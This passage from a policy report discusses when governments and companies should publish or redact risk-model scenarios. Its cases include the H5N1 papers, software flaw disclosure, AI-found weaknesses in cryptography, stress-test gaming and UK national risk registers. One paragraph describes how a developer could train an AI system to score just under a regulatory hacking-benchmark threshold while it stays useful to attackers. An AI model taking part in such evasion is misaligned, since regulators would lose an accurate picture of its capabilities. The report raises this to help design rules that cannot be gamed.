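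The benefits of publication can be just as uncertain. If publishing has a three-in-a-million chance of leading someone to close a gap in time to prevent the catastrophe, it is worth $3 million a year. An uplift of two in a million costs $2 million. The decision depends on which of these two tiny probabilities is larger, and a tenfold error in either estimate could reverse it. This is a practical problem for AI risk models. Jackson and colleagues, who focus on catastrophic misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, find that analysts of catastrophic AI risk have few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios.

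When the estimates are this poor, an agency has good reason to withhold a scenario at first, because it can publish later but cannot take back what it has published. That only justifies a delay, so the agency should set a date for reviewing the decision, since the same reasoning would otherwise keep the scenario secret forever.

The rule is easier to apply to many scenarios without an attacker, such as an AI system failing during routine use. Publishing these scenarios often gives no uplift, although someone may be able to deliberately cause what analysts modelled as an accident, a familiar worry about chemical plants.

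### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and that December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

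The board was trying to contain a data hazard. It was too late to contain the idea, because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September and the press had reported it widely.

The plan also required a way to send the full papers to scientists and health officials who could use them, and nobody managed to set one up in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, mostly of flu researchers and public health experts. The participants favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly so that laboratories tracking wild viruses could watch for the genetic changes the papers identified.

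The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised text made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board had heard more about the benefits for surveillance. Board member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter that the organizers had biased the meeting towards publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

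In terms of the release rule, the majority had lowered its estimate of the danger and raised its estimate of the benefit, but did not quantify either. Six members heard the same evidence about Fouchier's paper and disagreed. No known attack has since used the papers, but because such attacks are so rare, this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

### Disclosing software flaws

Software flaws provide much better data, because there are thousands of them and attacks leave traces that researchers can count. Someone who discovers a flaw can publish it at once or privately tell the software's maker, who may then release a repair, called a patch. Publication informs attackers, but it also warns users and presses the maker to release a patch.

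Publicly disclosing a software flaw speeds up its repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, with records from a public database. They compared how quickly software makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public.

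An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) measured attacks using honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break into them. Attacks on flaws that were already public fell after the maker released a patch. But attacks jumped and then gradually declined when the patch was the first public sign of a flaw, so a patch can alert attackers to a weakness.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The largest rise in attacks after disclosure was 100,000-fold, but it started from a very low level because attackers had used the secret flaws sparingly. The study has no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret.

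In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used attack records to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. With full disclosure, attacks started earlier and spread to more targets, but their total number did not change. Mitra and Ransbotham did not assign flaws to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

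These studies suggest that publication starts a race between attackers and defenders. Someone who finds a software flaw can give defenders a head start by telling the maker first and publishing after a fixed period, whether or not a patch is ready. CERT/CC's standard period is 45 days, and Google's security researchers generally allow 90.

A government could treat parts of a risk model the same way if someone can repair the weakness. In the invented example, it could report the flaw in the third step to its owner, wait for the repair and then publish. This would not help with a scenario that exploits human gullibility or a shortage of hospital beds, which no company can patch. The numbers are also old, and AI may have sped up both attack and repair since they were collected. These studies cannot show which has sped up more.

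### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Much of the internet's security relies on cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In late November 2026 people began to suspect that AI had solved one of them, which would have created a weakness that took years to patch everywhere. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used method. Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was examining the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab Gain Traction* (Tangermann, 2026). The papers that Anthropic then published concerned different methods and posed no practical threat.

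On December 2, however, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It called these discoveries and quantum computing a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that day, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

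Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and they released only part of what they knew.

| Item | Released on December 5? | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses exist in cryptography that protects the internet | Yes | Idea |
| They lie in the mathematics and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards | Yes | Idea |
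| Which algorithms are weak | No | Attention |
| How the companies found the weaknesses | No | Data |
| Exactly when they found them | No | Signalling |

By then, outsiders had already made a good guess about the algorithms. On December 2 the NSA had also published a checklist of algorithms for organisations to look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that it covered the smaller elliptic curves, which are also widely used in cryptography, but not RSA. He concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA reported no progress in building a quantum computer, so he also inferred that the attack did not need one. He suggested, based on the phrase "immediate and widespread", that the attack might be barely practical and too expensive for most organisations.

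Others read the same documents differently. Garrett (2026) pointed out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm's absence from the approved list does not imply that it is insecure. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to treat "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" as suspect, according to reactions collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). An engineer who followed Prince would have distrusted RSA, while one who followed Valsorda might have used it as a stopgap.

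On December 7 the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography (cited in Tangermann, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, 2026). Valsorda had identified the right family of algorithms. Withholding the name therefore gave little protection against experts, who could draw the same conclusion from the checklist, but it left less expert readers guessing. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, 2026).

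The case for withholding the method is stronger under the release rule. Most defenders need to know only that they should change systems, whereas an attacker would need the method or would have to rediscover it. The main drawback is that independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weakness is. Anthropic had made the opposite choice about other findings in July 2026, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks in detail. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them risked little immediate harm.

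How long the secret will last depends on how easily others can repeat the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could soon do the same. In the *New York Times*'s slightly different account, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI already knew that such a result existed, its success would be an example of an idea hazard and weaker evidence that others would find the weakness unprompted.

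Markets reacted before the companies issued their statement. Bitcoin's owners authorize payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and its price closed near $59,600 on December 1, according to The Rupture Brief. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports a low of $50,926 on December 3 and quotes an analyst who attributed that day's selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography. By early December 5 the price was below $41,000. The companies' statement lifted it from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, but it had lost that gain by mid-afternoon.

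Neither the announcements nor their vagueness explains the whole fall. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts the price on December 5 at about half its level on November 4, which implies an earlier price of around $82,000. More than half of the month's fall therefore came before the NSA's warning, though the rumours may have caused some of that earlier drop. Naming elliptic curves at once might also have pushed the price even lower by giving investors a definite reason to sell.

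The partial disclosure also did some good, none of which required publishing the method. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, and other large technology companies urged everyone to switch. Within hours of the NSA's warning, someone moved coins to more secure addresses from four bitcoin wallets that had been untouched since the currency's first year.

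### Gaming by regulated firms

A regulated company can misuse a risk model without attacking anyone. If it knows how the model works, it may be able to improve its score without becoming any safer. The US Federal Reserve has argued for years over this problem in its bank stress tests.

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine each bank's required capital, the funding from its owners that can absorb losses. The Federal Reserve published the recession scenarios and the results but kept the full models confidential. In a 2019 disclosure policy, it explained that banks with access to the full models could adjust their businesses to improve their results without reducing their risks. They might also all buy the assets the models treated as safe, so a single shock would hurt them all. And if they copied the official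 models instead of developing their own, they would all miss any risks those models missed.

The same policy released more information, including ranges of estimated loss rates for groups of loans and the losses the models predicted for hypothetical portfolios. Banks still objected that they could not check or challenge models that determined their legal obligations. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on the models and scenarios.

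In October 2025 the Federal Reserve released detailed documentation of its stress-test models and proposed to publish the models and seek comments before making major changes to them. Michael Barr, a member of its board, voted against the proposals and warned that they would weaken the tests. In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so it could consider the comments on the models before calculating new requirements.

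An older case shows another drawback of publication. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance American mortgages, had published its stress-test model as a formal rule. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the model badly underestimated losses in the housing crash. They blame a house-price scenario that was too mild and a model that the regulator never updated while the rule was in force. This is evidence about outdated models more than about gaming, but formal publication can contribute to the problem if every correction requires new rule-making.

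The release rule needs adjusting for this kind of misuse. It should weigh the accuracy that the model loses when firms respond to it against the benefits of publishing, which include fairness to firms that must obey the results. The regulator also knows who the firms are and can inspect them, an advantage it lacks against criminals.

The same AI risk model could be open to both kinds of misuse in different places. Suppose the government publishes a rule that it will raise the second probability in the invented example from 0.2 to 0.3 once an AI system solves more than half of a named set of hacking exercises. A developer could train its system to solve just under half of them while leaving it equally useful to attackers. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this rule. Details of the unrepaired flaw in the third step, however, would help an attacker but not a developer seeking a better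 score. An agency that redacts only what would help attackers could therefore still publish a model that developers can game.

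## Ways to redact a scenario and what each costs the reader

Officials who decide that part of a scenario is too dangerous to publish must also choose what readers will see in its place. A black bar, a vaguer word and a range of numbers can all protect the same secret, but they leave readers with very different amounts of information. How much readers lose also depends on whether they want to compare two policies, decide how much to spend, or test a policy that the model's owners never considered.

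### Deletion

Deletion protects the removed material best, but it can make the remaining text misleading or less useful, because the parts of a risk model depend on each other. Suppose the agency cuts the third step of the invented example, with its chance of 0.1, and doesn't mark the cut. A reader who multiplies the remaining numbers gets an expected annual loss of 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $500 million = $1 billion, ten times the figure in the full version. If the agency marks the cut, the reader at least knows that $1 billion is an upper limit. Whether or not the cut is marked, nobody outside the agency can judge Policy B, because it works by lowering the chance of passing the third step.

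Software makers face a similar problem with threat models, which describe what could go wrong with a product and how its design guards against it. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) advise editors to write new context wherever the remaining text depends on something they removed. They also warn against removing whole threats. Leaving out a threat that the maker has not dealt with may give attackers a hint. They want makers to keep the threats they have dealt with, because leaving those out does not help attackers but looks like an oversight. This advice comes from experience, and they leave it to others to test.

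People also tend to delete more than a redaction rule requires. In the early 2000s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to limit the release of plant-specific information that "would clearly aid in planning an assault". By the NRC's account, people took this to cover entire reactor risk models and their results. In October 2004 the agency's executive director proposed new guidance, *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes 2004), which would withhold whatever "could reasonably be expected to be useful to potential adversaries". That wording is no narrower than the old wording, but the guidance came with examples. According to the NRC's slides, *Withholding Criteria*, staff should release risk information unless it shows new or temporary weaknesses in a plant. The examples probably did more than the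 general wording to stop staff from deleting too much.

An agency could use an AI system to redact a scenario, but the results may be unreliable. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a paper on sharing intelligence about cyber threats, describes an experiment in which AI models edited an incident report that identified people and organisations. The models cut too much when told to prioritise privacy and leaked sensitive details when told to prioritise usefulness. No simple rule works for some details, such as an internal network address, which can identify the victim but also help other defenders. The experiment used only one report, but 17 of the 18 practitioners in the paper's survey also had difficulty keeping sensitive information out of what they shared.

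### Categories in place of names

An agency can replace a named power company with "an electricity supplier" and a named gang with "a criminal group". Readers still see every step of the scenario and every number, so they can run the risk model.

Redaction most hurts the readers who need to act. Suppose 50 companies fit a redacted description, but only one has an unrepaired flaw. If each spends $1 million looking for it, the industry spends $50 million to protect one company, which the agency could have warned privately for almost nothing. The search might still be worthwhile if it turned up flaws the agency didn't know about.

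A category can also be too broad to be useful. "Malicious actors" includes criminals, who may give up when an attack stops being profitable, and foreign intelligence services, which may not. Someone testing a policy that makes attacks more expensive needs to know which kind of attacker the scenario involves. A better label omits the attacker's name but includes its skill, motive and budget. Meta's safety framework describes targets in a similar way. One of its scenarios, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce in their paper on thresholds, involves a fully patched corporate network that follows best security practice. It names no company, but readers can tell how well the target is defended.

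### Ranges in place of numbers

Suppose the agency publishes the three chances in the invented example as 0.3–0.7, 0.1–0.3 and 0.05–0.2, and leaves the 20 attempts and the $500 million unchanged. The lowest and highest possible losses are then:

20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $500 million = $15 million

20 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $500 million = $420 million

No single range spans more than a factor of four, but the result spans a factor of 28.

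The agency can still publish the policies' effects if it gives them as proportions. Publishing that Policy B lowers the third chance from 0.1 to 0.08 would reveal the hidden number. Instead, the agency can say that Policy A removes half of the loss and costs $10 million a year, while Policy B removes a fifth and costs $5 million. If the expected annual loss is L million dollars, the net benefit in millions is 0.5L − 10 for A and 0.2L − 5 for B. A therefore beats B when 0.3L is greater than 5, or when the loss is above about $16.7 million. As before, A breaks even at a loss of $20 million and B at $25 million.

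| Expected annual loss | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | −$2.5 million | −$2 million | −$6 million |
| $20 million | $0 | −$1 million | −$3 million |
| $50 million | $15 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| $100 million (full version) | $40 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| $420 million | $200 million | $79 million | $237 million |

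A reader of the public version can rank A above B over almost the whole range. At the low end, the reader can't tell whether the government should spend anything. The ranges also don't show whether the government should add B to A. Once A has halved the loss, B removes only a tenth of the original amount, so its $5 million is worth spending only if the original loss is above $50 million. The full version shows that the government should buy both policies.

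The low end is less likely than it looks, because all three chances would have to be near the bottom of their ranges at once. If each chance is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range and the three vary independently, the loss is below $20 million in less than 0.1% of cases and below $50 million in about 9%. But Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that most current risk models assume independence without good reason. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. If the three chances rose and fell together, the loss would be below $20 million in about 5% of cases and below $50 million in about 24%. An agency could tell readers which assumption is closer to the truth without revealing any of the three numbers.

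It could also run the full model and publish a range for the loss itself. A range of $60 million to $200 million would be enough to show that both policies are worth buying, and would reveal much less about each step.

Ranges work badly for policies that set a chance to a fixed level instead of reducing it by a proportion. A rule that held the third chance at 0.08 would remove 60% of the loss if the chance had been 0.2, and none of it if the chance had been 0.05. But readers lose little from a range if the owners never had a precise number. Workshop participants doubted that finer detail was justified when the data are poor, since it can make a model look more accurate than it is. If the agency's own experts put the third chance anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, publishing that range hides only their best guess.

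### Merging scenarios

Publishing one total for several scenarios conceals how much each contributes. The total may be all a minister needs to set an overall budget, but it can badly misrepresent the kind of risk involved.

Two further invented scenarios each have an expected annual loss of $10 million. In the first, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1 chance of success, and each success does $1 million of harm. In the second, they make one attempt a year with a 0.01 chance of success, and a success does $1 billion of harm. Merged, the scenarios have an expected loss of $20 million a year from about ten successes, or an average of $2 million per success. A reader would picture frequent small incidents that companies could absorb, when half of the expected loss comes from a disaster that happens once a century on average. The agency could avoid this by merging only scenarios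 with similar harm per success, or by publishing the largest single loss in the group.

Merging scenarios also limits policy testing. A new policy that halves the loss from the first scenario would save $5 million a year, but a reader who knows just the $20 million total can tell only that it would save between nothing and $10 million.

### A representative scenario in place of a real one

Owners can keep a real scenario secret and publish a typical or fictional one that resembles it. The UK's National Risk Register takes a related approach. The public version reads as a complete account, with every step and number in place.

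The NRC has published a detailed risk model of this kind. A nuclear operator volunteered information about a working plant as it stood in 2012, and the NRC changed some of that information to fit its own assumptions and modelling methods. Readers can learn how analysts build a full-scale model, but not how safe the plant is now. The NRC says that these reports will not be the sole basis for any regulatory decision about a specific plant.

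A substitute scenario can have the same expected loss as the real one and still mislead readers about which policies work. Suppose the agency replaces the chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The expected annual loss is still $100 million, because the product of the chances is still 0.01. Policy A lowers the first chance to 0.25. This halves the loss in the real scenario but appears useless in the substitute, where the first chance is already 0.1. The agency could check that both versions rank the policies it knows about in the same order. It could not do this for policies that outsiders have yet to propose, which publication is supposed to encourage.

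One scenario may also fail to represent the others. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a single representative attack can cover even a year of risk, because attackers and defenders keep changing what they do. Owners who choose the example could also choose a mild one.

### A yes-or-no finding in place of content

Sometimes readers need only the answer to a question. With the earlier limit of $60 million a year, the agency can announce that the expected loss is too high and that Policy A would bring it under the limit but Policy B would not. Outsiders learn none of the model's numbers, but they also can't tell how bad the situation is, because the agency would say the loss is too high whether it was $61 million or $6 billion.

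The method is only as useful as the question it answers. If readers know whether the loss is above $50 million, they can decide whether to buy both policies, which they could not do from the ranges, and the answer discloses very little. But if the cost of B rose to $12 million, adding it to A would pay only when the original loss was above $120 million. Readers would then need another answer, and each answer narrows down the hidden number.

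The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives yes-or-no findings on four widely used AI platforms but labels them only A to D.

The cryptography warnings of December 2026 show how publishing a finding without details can go wrong. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the first warnings left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that ruled out some possibilities, including any link between the weaknesses and Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which had already caused alarm. Exclusions like this slightly shorten an attacker's search, but they save defenders from worrying about the wrong systems. The agencies could have included some of them in the first announcement.

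A bare finding also gives readers nothing to check. Kohnfelder and Shostack imagine the extreme case, a published threat model with only one sentence, saying that the maker has dealt with every threat it found.

### Delayed release

Delaying publication is the only one of these methods that eventually gives readers the full scenario. It suits information that is sensitive only for a time, such as a flaw that someone is about to repair or the "temporary" plant weaknesses in the NRC's criteria.

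Readers go without the model during the delay, and it may be out of date when they receive it. If publication would have persuaded the government to adopt Policy A, a year's delay costs $40 million in lost net benefit. Suppose that better AI systems also raise the second probability from 0.2 to 0.3 during that year. The published model would then give an expected loss of $100 million when the true figure is $150 million. Policy A would still rank above Policy B, but an official with a limit of $60 million would wrongly conclude that Policy A meets it by reducing the loss to $50 million, when it would actually leave a loss of $75 million.

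Dating each number would warn readers of the problem. Jackson and colleagues also found that workshop participants generally agreed that owners should update a risk model when the evidence changes, regardless of schedule, such as after the release of a much more capable AI system or the appearance of a new kind of attack. An agency could similarly bring forward a delayed release when the flaw is repaired or the old numbers stop being useful to attackers.

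### Structure without parameters, and parameters without structure

Owners can also publish only part of a risk model, either its steps and links or its numbers. Some of the 22 experts at the workshop suggested that structure may often be more useful to share than raw parameter values, because the values may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues report this as a view from the discussion and do not test it.

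The invented example supports the first half of the claim. Without its structure, the model is a list: 20 attempts, $500 million, and chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If an attacker has to pass all three steps, the chance of success is 0.01 and the expected annual loss is $100 million. If the three are alternative routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the loss is $6.4 billion. A reader can't tell from the list which is right. *A SoK for SoCs* makes the same point about intelligence files on computer intrusions, which become "disconnected lists" without the links between entries. Readers may also find the links hard to rebuild. The AI models in that study correctly classified 19 of 21 pieces of software, but the paper warns recipients to check every link the models drew.

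Someone who has the structure but not the numbers can do much more. A hospital group in another country can put in its own figures, and a critic can add a fourth checkpoint or look for missing routes and for relationships between parameters that the modellers left out. As Jackson and colleagues note, five parameters make ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters make 45. In the earlier version of the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, ignoring one such relationship hid $25 million of expected loss a year. A reader with the diagram could notice that it has no node for skill.

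Readers can rank some policies from the structure alone. When attackers must pass every step, halving any one of the chances halves the loss, so Policy A prevents more harm than Policy B whatever the numbers are. The structure isn't enough when attackers can choose between routes. If two routes have chances of 0.3 and 0.2, closing the first is better because it leaves a chance of 0.2 rather than 0.3, but a reader without the numbers can't tell which one to close. A finance ministry also can't tell from the structure whether the loss is above $20 million.

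The experts' claim therefore holds for people who have their own data and want to test policies, but not for investment decisions, where a single total would be more useful than the whole diagram. An agency that doesn't want to publish the total or the diagram could still release its ranking of policies. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models may estimate very different losses yet agree on which policies work best, and readers can put more trust in a ranking that several models share.

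### When the structure is the dangerous part

The workshop paper also reports support for reserving some structural components, along with parameters and detailed scenarios, for trusted technical bodies. This need not conflict with the preference for sharing structure, because structure can be described in more or less detail. Saying that an attacker must pass three steps helps nobody carry out an attack. Naming the steps, or saying that the third relies on an unrepaired flaw in a particular product, gives more structural detail. The agency could publish the diagram, label the third step "gets past a technical control" and keep the 0.1.

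The NRC's criteria similarly separate general from specific information. They allow the release of a reactor's general design and most risk information, but not detailed layout drawings. The structure of a risk model is different from a layout, although some risk models come close to one. A fault tree, for example, works backwards from an accident through the failures that could cause it, and identifies the smallest combinations that would be enough. This is useful teaching material when the plant is imaginary, but for a named plant it may amount to a list of targets, which an attacker could use without knowing any of the probabilities.

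The danger also varies between fields. In cybersecurity, an agency that takes its steps from the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue reveals little beyond which steps it chose and in what order. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. An agency modelling one of these would have to work out the steps itself, and its list might be the first of its kind. The probabilities might be little more than experts' guesses and of little use to an attacker. In that case, it would be safer to publish the parameters and withhold the structure, the reverse of what the workshop participants suggested.

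Kohnfelder and Shostack's argument against keeping threat models secret is a good one for software companies but fits governments less well. They argue that if publishing a threat model would help attackers, the product probably has a real weakness that its maker should fix rather than hide. They add that determined attackers succeed without that help, as when the Stuxnet computer worm reached Iran's secret nuclear site at Natanz. A software company can redesign its own product, but a government can't redesign every power company's network, and some biological weaknesses have no fix. Kohnfelder and Shostack also defend threat models as descriptions of how a maker has secured a product rather than how to break it, whereas a scenario in a government risk model describes the attacker's steps.

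### What AI companies have published

AI companies have some experience of publishing scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company has a risk model for every type of risk it identifies, and has published the models "with potentially dangerous information redacted". For full marks, a company must also publish its method, the experts involved, a list of scenarios, and the risk models it decided not to prioritize.

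| Score on this criterion | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| 10% | G42, Amazon, Magic, Naver, Cohere |
| 0% | Microsoft |

The criterion has little effect on the overall result. It makes up 40% of the mark for risk modelling, which is 40% of the mark for identifying risks, which is a quarter of the total. A perfect score would add 4 percentage points (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04), and Meta and xAI earned 2 points each.

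The two leading companies published mostly structure. Meta gives a threat scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent, with examples of the AI capabilities that would make it possible. xAI sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The assessors call these steps the only risk model published in any of the frameworks and praise them as the industry's leading practice. They don't say how general such steps should be, although in biology the structure may be the dangerous part. None of the twelve companies published probabilities or severities for its risk models, so readers can't calculate a loss from any of them.

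The scores describe the frameworks of 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced its own. The assessors come from SaferAI, which also employs most of the team behind the six-step modelling method, so they have a stake in companies publishing risk models. More importantly, they scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company that built a thorough risk model and redacted all of it could receive the same low score as a company that never built one.

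## How national risk registers make classified scenarios public

The British government has published versions of its classified scenarios since 2008, when it released its first National Risk Register, a list of emergencies that could seriously damage the country. The register is based on a classified document now called the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and runs to 223 pages. A short companion, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the method and gives the number of risks as 95, ranging from heatwaves to attacks with nuclear material.

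### From the classified assessment to the public register

The government describes each risk through a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flood scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses services such as electricity for several weeks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), which announced the new edition, calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction.

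An internal paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released describes how officials have produced the classified scores. Expert groups review the risks. One covers cyber attacks, and another covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Once everyone has agreed on a scenario, a Cabinet Office unit sends departments a spreadsheet, where they fill in the scenario's likelihood and impacts.

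Choosing one scenario per risk makes planning manageable, but planning then depends heavily on which scenario is chosen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had relied too heavily on a single scenario of pandemic influenza.

Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, defines the percentage as the chance that the worst-case scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including those to human welfare, essential services and the economy, and base the score on the most severe consequences.

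These scores leave out most of a risk model. In the invented example, attackers make 40 attempts in two years, each with a 0.01 chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. On the register's scale, the two policies would look like this:

| | Chance of a success within two years | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 33% | Above 25% |
| Policy A | 18% | 5–25% |
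| Policy B | 27% | Above 25% |
| Both | 15% | 5–25% |

A reader would see Policy A move the scenario down a band. Policy B would appear to have no effect, either alone or added to A, although it avoids $20 million of loss a year for $5 million. The reader also couldn't test a policy of their own, because a single band has replaced the number of attempts and every step of the attack.

### What the register leaves out

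Earlier editions of the UK's *National Risk Register* revealed less. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised the secrecy of the government's risk assessment and recommended publishing its contents except where that would endanger national security. Officials first based the register directly on the classified assessment in the 2023 edition. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the foreword that it excluded information only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Even so, ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* found that some of the register's 89 entries lacked specific detail.

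The 2026 edition takes what the guide calls a "transparent by default" approach. In a passage about war and rivalry between states, the guide also says that the government doesn't publish or individually list "some highly sensitive areas", without counting or describing them. That explains much less than California's SB 53 requires of AI developers. A British reader who finds a detail missing from an entry may not know whether it was classified, commercially confidential or never estimated.

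The government sometimes announces that a scenario exists without publishing it. In July the Cabinet Office gave the name, year and general subject of a large home defence exercise, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW. The exercise will test how ministers and officials respond to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking, but the precise scenario will stay classified.

### An accident and an attack compared

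Water is a good comparison because the 2026 edition covers both an accidental loss of supply and a cyber attack on the supply. The details below come from the guide and from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, which summarises the new cyber scenarios.

| | Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | Cyber attack on water infrastructure |
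|---|---|---|
| Cause | Accidental damage | Someone gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive malware |
| Who causes it | Nobody in particular | "A malicious actor" |
| Likelihood | 5–25% | 5–25% |
| Period | Five years | Two years |
| Impact | 5, catastrophic | 3, moderate |
| What changed in 2026 | Impact rose, after analysis found much larger effects on essential services | New entry, reflecting reported attacks on the sector |

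An attack could be more than twice as likely in any given year as an accident in the same likelihood band, because attacks are assessed over two years and accidents over five. If the annual chance stays constant, 5–25% over two years is 2.5–13.4% a year, while 5–25% over five years is 1.0–5.6% a year. A planner who reads only the matrix, the grid on which the government plots all the risks, could easily miss this difference.

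Verbal labels for likelihood don't help much either. The guide labels a 5–25% likelihood "High", but Infosecurity Magazine describes the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels can be right, because the band is the second highest of five, and "highly unlikely" means roughly 10–20% on the scale British intelligence analysts use.

The attack scores 3 for impact, two levels below the accident, even though it could disrupt water and sewage services for a large population and take several months to recover from. One possible reason is that the attack affects one company, while the accident affects many. A likelier one is that the government scores cyber attacks as a group, since new scenarios for attacks on data centres and police systems have exactly the same scores as the attack on water, and the guide's matrix has a single entry, number 11, for cyber attacks. If so, the 3 is not an estimate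 for water, and a water company would be wrong to conclude that an attack would do less harm than an accident.

Data centres show a similar difference. The matrix gives accidental disruption of data infrastructure an impact of 4, one level above the cyber attacks, and places both in the 5–25% likelihood band.

The data centre attack also shows that the scores can be too broad to guide a spending decision. Infosecurity Magazine gives its impact as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. These are probably the limits of the "moderate" level rather than estimates for this attack, so the real scenario may involve no deaths. If the attack would cost between £100 million and £1 billion and has a 2.5–13.4% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is between £2.5 million and £134 million. A finance ministry could not tell from this range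 whether to pay £10 million a year for a programme that prevented every such attack. The calculation also leaves out milder attacks, which may cost more in total because they are more common.

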